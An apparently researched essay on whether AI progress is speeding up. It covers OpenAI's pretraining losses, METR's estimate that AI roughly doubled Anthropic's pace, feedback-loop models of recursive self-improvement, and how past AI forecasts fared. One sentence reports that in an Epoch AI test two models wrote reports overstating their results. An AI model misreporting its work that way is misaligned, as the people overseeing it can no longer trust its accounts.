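A bend in a single chart can't prove that AI ability has accelerated, because stretching parts of the axis can straighten any rising curve. Comparisons between subjects are somewhat more informative. Epoch AI used nearly the same statistical model to build its mathematics and WeirdML indexes, but found acceleration only in mathematics. The choice of axis alone can't easily explain that difference, though the short WeirdML record might.

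## Is the latest speed-up a one-time catch-up or a lasting change?

Progress at two leading AI companies seems to have sped up. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, and Anthropic's models have gained capability at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025. How long the speed-up lasts depends on what caused it.

### Three explanations

Suppose the score of a company's AI models normally rises by 10 points a year, but this year it rises by 20. If the company made a one-time gain, for instance by finishing work that had fallen behind schedule, the score will keep the extra 10 points but rise by only about 10 the next year. If the company found a better way to develop models, the score may go on rising by 20 points a year. And if AI systems now do part of the research, each better model speeds up work on the next one, so the score will rise by more than 20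 points next year and more again the year after.

A single fast year looks the same in all three cases, and statistical tests would need a far longer data series to tell them apart. Looking at what each company changed, and whether other measures moved at the same time, is more helpful.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. As Kaplan explains, Pachocki wanted AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only once they could monitor and understand their models well enough. OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

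Cotra and Denain estimated that the pace rose sevenfold in February 2026, from 0.022 a year to 0.156, by fitting these results with two straight lines that meet at a bend. With so few models, the ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's range is four to ten times.

OpenAI was mostly catching up, according to gw, after two years of failing to scale up pretraining had caused the earlier flat stretch. Around March 2026, the company finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then trained a few larger models with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this is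 true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

GPT-4.5 gives some support to the catch-up explanation. It was an unusually large model from February 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out after the bend. OpenAI could therefore reach that loss a year earlier, at least with a model that was expensive to run. Part of the 2026 fall in loss brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had reached before.

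The catch-up reading implies that OpenAI's normal pace is roughly 0.043 a year. Loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after February, a rate of 0.156 a year. If that drop included two years of delayed progress as well as the nine months' own, it represents 2.75 years of work, which gives the lower figure. This is about twice the 0.022 that Cotra and Denain found for the earlier period, because that period included the years when pretraining was stuck. If gw's account is right, the decline in loss should slow to a little over a quarter of its present rate, but not to 0.022.

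The backlog may not have run out yet. OpenAI's chart also shows an unreleased model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, and its loss is even lower.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart might come from how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Ord also points out that the sample consists of code. Companies now train their models on more code than they used to, so loss on code could fall quickly without a similar improvement on other text.

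Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the choice of text affects the results. He measured the losses of the base versions of 19 reasoning models on code, web pages and a mixture of other material, using only text written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main results hardly changed with the kind of text. But he tested only models that anyone can download, and most were not from OpenAI. The check makes a general bias towards code less likely, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's sample is representative.

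Another possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they should next to GPT-4. That could make progress before 2026 look too slow and inflate the sevenfold ratio, but it wouldn't make loss appear to fall faster among the later models if they all use the newer tokenizer.

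Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks they also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

The Claude losses that 机器之心 reports did not fall faster later in 2026. They fell by 0.025 a year from February 2025 to April 2026 and by 0.022 a year from April to November 2026. These figures may understate recent progress, because the curve also includes an internal model with a lower loss than any of the others. Even so, a sevenfold speed-up looks specific to OpenAI, as one would expect if OpenAI had a backlog that Anthropic lacked.

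### Why capability scores show no matching bend

If pretraining suddenly improved seven times as fast, we might expect OpenAI's models to improve much faster on benchmarks too. According to figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-4.5 had a loss about 0.027 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. If every fall of 0.027 added 10 points, a fall of 0.156 a year would add nearly 60 points a year, but the best ECI score has been rising by about 19 points a year.

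One pair of models can't show how many points a given drop in loss generally corresponds to, and the same drop may correspond to fewer points when the loss is already low. But the gap is large, and METR says that neither the ECI nor its own Capability Index changed slope when the loss began to fall faster.

On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they answer. Both indexes let models write at length, so a model that gains more from doing so can score higher without a lower pretraining loss. Scores rose from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3 with almost no change in loss, which fits this explanation.

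By this account, OpenAI's models have improved through both better pretraining and better use of output tokens, and the share from each has varied over time. For the overall pace to have stayed the same in 2026, gains from better token use must have slowed as gains from pretraining sped up. METR offers this only as a possible explanation, in a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

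Ivanov's results make it plausible that both kinds of gain matter. He fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models whose base models had the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss.

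OpenAI's loss data are therefore good evidence that its pretraining has recovered, but weak evidence that overall AI capability has started to improve faster. If pretraining replaced reasoning as the main source of gains, OpenAI needed the faster fall in loss just to keep improving at its previous pace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence from Anthropic concerns capability more directly. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

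METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate, which also draws on other evidence, is that the pace has doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks and compares the present pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025.

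METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2, without AI's help it would have risen only to about 1.2. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal internal polls, some put the speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave those answers little weight. METR also found that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change.

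Readers can't check much of this and have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, so the redactions don't suggest that it was hiding its real view. But METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

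In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher whose favoured explanation for the speed-up was a "[redacted non-AI factor]". Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor.

The speed-up also shrank from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own record may be the better guide.

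### One doubling for each company?

nostalgebraist offers a different reason for the gap. The ECI frontier sped up in 2024, but that was mainly because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Anthropic then caught up and took the lead, so the frontier followed OpenAI's trend for a while and Anthropic's after that.

Each company doubled its pace once. If the whole industry had doubled its pace twice, the frontier would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist asks why we shouldn't conclude that Anthropic's speed-up had the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and simply came a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to AI coding agents, which weren't good enough yet, so something else can evidently double a company's pace.

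The nearly constant pace of the leading ECI score since mid-2024 is consistent with this so far. But Anthropic was still behind for a while after it sped up, so its faster pace would show up in the leading score only after it took the lead.

Anthropic's earlier models weaken the argument. The three Claude Sonnet models with the same pretraining loss, released over the eight months to February 2025, scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. That is a gain of 15 points a year, probably almost all from training after pretraining. Anthropic was therefore already getting large gains from this kind of training well before late 2025. It may still have been using little reinforcement learning compared with OpenAI, but outsiders don't know how much it used or when it increased the amount.

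The cause of the 2024 speed-up is also not entirely clear. Epoch AI points out that three changes came within a few months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers used more computing power for each answer.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's faster pace will last but won't turn into runaway progress. OpenAI's pace also doubled, and it stayed high for at least a year afterward. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the frontier rose steadily, at 14 points a year compared with 6 for other models. But as Ord argued, large-scale reinforcement learning could run out of easy gains. dprkay suspects that companies already use so much of their training compute on it that they may be unable to double its share again.

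### A jump, a steeper slope, or both?

Anthropic's record since late 2025 also includes Mythos, a new family of models larger than its Opus models. Moving to a larger family can produce a one-time jump in scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI developing better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The internal models in METR's data don't fit that account, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

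dprkay redrew METR's chart with several other trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the scores quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Anthropic to start benefiting from its new model gave 1.69 times. dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

These are fits by eye to a few noisy scores, and dprkay says the whole pattern may be noise. But they do show how much the choice of line matters. If the fit includes a jump, a lasting cause has to explain a little less of the speed-up, but a pace that is still 60 or 70 percent higher would be a large change.

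### When would AI research speed itself up?

AI can help researchers without setting off runaway progress. What matters is how strongly each improvement in AI leads to the next one. Suppose that making AI software 1 percent better raises a company's total research effort by *a* percent. Suppose too that 1 percent more research effort, once it has had time to add up, makes the software *r* percent better. An improvement of 1 percent then leads to a further improvement of k percent, where

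k = a × r

That leads to another k² percent, and so on. If k is above 1, every round is larger than the last, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and researchers. If k is below 1, the rounds shrink and add up to a finite total:

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

In this case, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − k), but the company still needs more chips, people or money to maintain that pace.

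| Strength of the loop, k | Pace compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| Above 1 | Keeps rising without more chips or people |

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. This is the same condition when AI does all the research, so that *a* is about 1 and the outcome depends only on *r*. They also consider two things that could slow the loop, the increasing computing power researchers may need to discover better methods and the time it takes to train each new model.

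The need for computing power could make it harder for progress to sustain itself. In Tadepalli's model of Anthropic's research, doubling research labour while compute stays fixed multiplies progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If better AI adds only labour, *a* is 0.55 and *r* has to exceed 1.8 for progress to sustain itself. But better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need, so the actual threshold may be lower.

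### How strong is the loop now?

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. That would put k between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI would raise the pace of progress by 11 to 25 percent. Many informed people had similar expectations. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

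METR's assessment, published six weeks after Naam's essay, suggests a stronger loop. If Anthropic's pace is 2 and would be 1.2 without AI, AI makes it 1.67 times as fast, so k is 0.4. METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3. If AI still accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up at each end, k would be between about 0.2 and 0.5. The lower end matches the top of Naam's range, and the upper end is still well below 1.

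This calculation assumes the speed-up will last, but it is only about a year old. If coding agents gave Anthropic a sudden boost, part of the extra pace could fade as the easiest new projects run out, and k would be lower than it looks. But the benefits of new tools can take months to reach a finished model, and *a* should rise as AI takes over more of the work. Raising k from 0.4 to 0.6 would increase the pace from 1.7 to 2.5 times what it would be without AI, so progress could accelerate for years without becoming self-sustaining.

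Tom Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence with compute held fixed.

Evidence about individual researchers is consistent with AI having a substantial but limited effect on the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A company speeds up by less, because it still has to wait for chips and experiments. With Tadepalli's exponent, doubling research labour would make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

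### Do better methods depend on more compute?

The loop may be weaker than it looks, because some methods, such as the transformer, bring larger benefits as compute grows. Past improvements came while compute was increasing quickly. If compute had stayed fixed, the same research might have achieved much less, so estimates of *r* from those years could be too high.

The size of this effect could decide the argument. If the 88 percent of gains that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to such methods disappeared with fixed compute, *r* would be about eight times smaller, a reduction as large as the whole shortfall Naam estimated.

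Davidson accepts that methods of this kind count against a runaway loop, but his argument that companies measure progress over short periods implies a much smaller correction. If methods make training six times as efficient each year, the 17 percent a year in his example is about 9 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and *r* would fall by about 9 percent.

The loop could be a tenth weaker than past data imply, or eight times weaker, depending on measurements that companies haven't published.

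### Can AI invent new training methods?

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* describes a more direct test from October 2026. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models hadn't seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

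This is consistent with METR's estimate. In the test, AI had to come up with a major idea alone, while at Anthropic people choose the direction and AI does much of the coding and analysis. EconoTimes reports that METR found AI had yet to carry out important model-training tasks independently. A research group can move much faster when its engineering takes days instead of weeks, even if all its best ideas still come from people.

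But that kind of help has a limit. If engineering took up half of the work and AI made it instantaneous, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. To raise the pace much further, AI also has to get better at choosing experiments and finding new methods. Epoch AI's test covered a single method, so it can't show how quickly AI is improving at those tasks.

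### What to watch for in 2027

The AECI gives the clearest numerical test. dprkay estimates the recent trend at about 29 points a year, and dividing that by the 1.9-fold speed-up gives an earlier pace of about 15. The table shows how far Anthropic's best score would rise from its current level. The feedback case assumes that the pace increases by half over the year.

| Explanation | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months |
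|---|---|---|
| One-time gain, then the old pace | 8 points | 15 points |
| Lasting change | 15 points | 29 points |
| Feedback from AI research | 16 points | 36 points |

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o3's score on the public ECI is about three points wide. With errors of that size, six months would be enough to recognize a return to the old pace. Distinguishing a lasting change from feedback would take about a year, or longer if the pace rose more gradually. Now that an Anthropic model leads the ECI, the public frontier should also begin to rise faster than 19 points a year if Anthropic keeps up its faster pace.

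If the loss on OpenAI's chart falls by about 0.04 over the year, that would favour gw's view that the speed-up is a one-time catch-up. A fall of 0.15 or more would be strong evidence against it. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. But another sudden fall in loss wouldn't by itself show that AI caused it, because human research could plausibly explain OpenAI's previous one.

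Comparing companies could help separate the causes. If nostalgebraist is right, a company that scales up reinforcement learning late should double its pace of progress once and then hold that new pace, even if AI does little of its research. If feedback is the main cause, the companies with the best internal models should pull further ahead, and progress should speed up some months after researchers start using each major model. It would also help to know how much of the research AI does. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. If AI's share of the work rose that far and scores kept rising at the same rate, the feedback loop would have to be weak.

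A deliberate slowdown would make all of these tests harder to interpret. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. If several companies did this, progress could slow in 2027 even if the self-improvement loop was getting stronger.

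## How have forecasts of an AI slowdown turned out?

Critics have been predicting an AI slowdown since at least 2022, so some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Most were premature, but they cover only a few years of a single technology. Official forecasters of energy and population have a longer record of expecting unusual trends to level off.

### Solar power and birth rates

In the main scenario of the International Energy Agency's 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, the world added less than 10 gigawatts of solar panels a year and had about 85 gigawatts by 2017. According to the German broadcaster DW, the actual total in 2017 was 315 gigawatts higher, and the world added 98.9 gigawatts in that year alone.

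The IEA repeated the error for years. Each new edition of its projections started from the latest, higher figure for yearly installations and then kept that figure roughly constant, according to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. The 2018 edition projected that installations would fall to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Commercial analysts also underestimated growth. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to reach no more than 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* notes that the industry soon passed that level, and in 2024 it installed about 600 gigawatts.

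The IEA defends its record by saying that it publishes scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario shows what would follow from a given set of policies, so it can be too low simply because governments later did more. That could excuse a few bad years, but the IEA also says it designed its model to replicate how energy markets work (pv magazine, *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth*, 2020), and such a model shouldn't keep missing in the same direction. A peer-reviewed study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, summarized by pv magazine, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The IEA projected slow trends well but solar's fast growth badly. It has since become much bolder about solar, and its 2024 edition has solar generation quadrupling by 2030 (Evans and Viisainen, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA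 data reveals*, 2024).

The United Nations' population projections are closer to real forecasts because they include probabilities. The low and high variants mark the 20th and 80th percentiles of the outcomes the UN considers possible. Where birth rates are already low, the UN models them as fluctuating around a long-run average, which builds in mean reversion.

In 2022, the UN projected that women in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have about 1.6 children on average over the coming decades, according to an OECD table. The OECD's *Fertility* shows that by the UN's 2024 revision, the average had already dropped to 1.46, and the UN projected a slow rise to 1.53.

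South Korea's statistics office made a similar error and then the opposite one. In 2021 it forecast that the birth rate would reach a low of 0.70 in 2024 and then recover. By December 2023 the decline looked worse, and the office postponed the recovery, forecasting 0.72 for that year and 0.65 for 2025 (The Japan Times, 2023). The rate was 0.72 in 2023, but it rose to 0.75 in 2024 and about 0.8 in 2025.

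### Three predictions that AI was stalling

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities and might stop holding, and that predicting the next word better isn't the same as understanding. In his view, larger models had become more fluent without becoming trustworthy. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

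Less than four months later, Google's Minerva model raised the best score on MATH, a set of contest problems, from about 7 percent to 50. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and did far better than its predecessors on a wide range of tests. The headline was wrong as a forecast of the next few years. Marcus was right that larger models would keep making things up, and his case for symbolic tools has held up better than his headline. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes AI agents that settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics using formal proof checkers, which are rule-based programs of the kind he had in mind. But he also dismissed a July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy". *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of important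 open problems by October 2026.

The second wave of predictions came in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the newest models were improving less than the companies had hoped. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

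This reporting was largely correct. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and the company's pretraining losses for 2023 to 2025, published two years after the press reports, are nearly flat. But it was a mistake to conclude that AI as a whole had stalled. In December 2024, weeks after the reports, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, from 2 to 24 percent, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55 to 71.7 percent. Reuters had described the new reasoning methods in its article, so a careful reader could have seen where further progress might come from.

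GPT-5 then disappointed many people in August 2025. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. They had some grounds, because OpenAI had encouraged high hopes and the new model was only modestly better than o3.

But o3 was less than four months old when GPT-5 came out. Even if time horizons double every four months, a model released four months after the last one should have only twice its horizon, so frequent releases make each step look small. GPT-5's horizon was roughly on METR's trend, and within six months Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon more than three times as long. People who had expected GPT-5 to be as big a leap as GPT-4 were wrong, and so were those who concluded that progress had plateaued when it wasn't.

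### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests are better evidence than famous predictions, which people remember because they were strikingly right or wrong. Contest organizers fix the questions in advance and count every answer.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared their predictions for 30 June 2022 with the results. The forecasters had expected 12.7 percent on MATH, and the best model scored 50.3. They had expected 57.1 percent on the academic test MMLU, and the result was about 68. Progress was somewhat faster than they predicted in recognizing actions in videos, and somewhat slower in recognizing images altered to fool a model.

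The forecast for MATH was far too low. A separate group that Steinhardt paid to forecast 2026 had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50 percent even by then. But Minerva's result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If they had fallen due a day earlier, when the record was about 7 percent, the MATH forecast would have been too high.

Forecasters did better the following year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the 2023 result on MATH, 69.6 percent, was slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. The professionals he had originally commissioned again forecast far too low on MMLU.

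The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world affairs. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
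| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four events depended on the same general improvement in language models, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000.

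Across the 38 questions FRI could score, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology too, and their forecasts there were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

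The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, and their forecasts have continued to run low. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which would be a return to the pace before 2024. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

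The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, failed almost as quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a score of 33 percent by the end of 2030, and that GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey. This miss is less significant than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them when earlier models had together already solved three.

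Forecasts about famous unsolved problems in mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar reward. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had expected faster progress than most, but had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent.

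### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who expected AI to advance quickly have predicted benchmark results well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
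|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
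| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were too low on three of the seven, too high on two and nearly exact on the other two. Forecasters who expected such machines after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them sooner, so accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who will be right over ten.

"AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, predicted slightly faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, that the world has moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Staff at the AI Futures Project ranked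 high in the 2025 survey, but some of them overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

### Promises that came too early

Optimists also have a long record of failed predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists.

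Tesla and Ford both missed their targets for self-driving cars. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla first carried paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in one city and with an employee in each car. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021, but in 2022 it shut down the venture that was developing the technology. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, did open a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but still only in a few cities.

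These forecasts could fail even if progress in the technology never slowed. Suppose a self-driving car makes a fatal mistake every 1,000 miles, and engineers halve that rate every year. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so the car would need almost 17 years to match them. Someone who watched it drive well for an afternoon would probably guess a much earlier date. The forecasters misjudged how reliable a car has to be before people can use it without a driver. It is easy to make the same mistake with time horizons, because a task counts as within a model's reach even if the model fails at it half the time.

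Leaders of AI companies have made similar errors over shorter periods. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. That didn't happen, though Narayanan says many teams had roughly reached that point by September 2026. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expect in six months has tended to take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) finds a worse record, with one success among five settled predictions, but this small tracker selects the most attention-grabbing claims, which are more likely to be wrong.

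Ordinary forecasters have overestimated some things too. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, examined a Metaculus tournament on AI after 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. The forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, the foundation found no evidence of bias in either direction.

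### What can a track record prove?

If a trend lasts ten years, a critic who predicts its end every year will be wrong nine times and right once. Someone who predicts another year of growth every time will be right nine times, but wrong in the year when a correct forecast would have been most useful. Counting correct forecasts therefore favours people who extend the trend, whether or not they understand what drives it.

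Stating forecasts as probabilities allows a fairer comparison. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a trend breaking in any given year at 5, 15 and 50 percent. The chance that it lasts six years is then 74, 38 and under 2 percent, respectively. Six years without a break are strong evidence against the third forecaster, but they favour the first over the second by only about two to one.

The AI forecasts also aren't independent tests. Nearly all of those from 2022 to 2026 concern the same technology in the same few years, and much of what surprised people came from one development, reasoning models. If OpenAI had found in 2024 that training models to reason didn't work, the press reports of that November might have been right that the boom was ending.

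Both sides remember past forecasts selectively. Essays about failed slowdown forecasts quote Marcus's headline but seldom mention anyone who rightly doubted in 2018 that the computing power used to train AI could keep doubling every 3.4 months. Sceptics tend to recall that robotaxis arrived later than forecast but forget that Minerva's maths results came sooner than forecast.

Still, forecasters can learn from repeated errors in the same direction. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or revert to the mean, so he often forecast halfway between the two. The faster trend held, and he reports that his forecasts improved once he relied on it. Naam, who doubts that AI will set off runaway progress, acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. But forecasters who correct for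 past errors are assuming that the trend will continue, and they may make the correction at the wrong time, as South Korea's statisticians did.

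## How should a forecaster weigh these arguments against the trend line?

Statistical tests can't yet show whether AI's fast pace will last, so a forecaster has to combine several kinds of weak evidence. A useful starting point is the forecast of someone who knows only how long the trend has lasted.

### Forecasting from age alone

Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed each other's careers, is the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave the idea a precise form in 1993. Suppose a trend has lasted T years, and we happen to look at it at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend has at least t more years to run if that share is no more than T/(T + t), so

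chance of lasting at least t more years = T/(T + t)

When t equals T, the chance is one half. The median forecast is therefore that the trend is halfway through its life.

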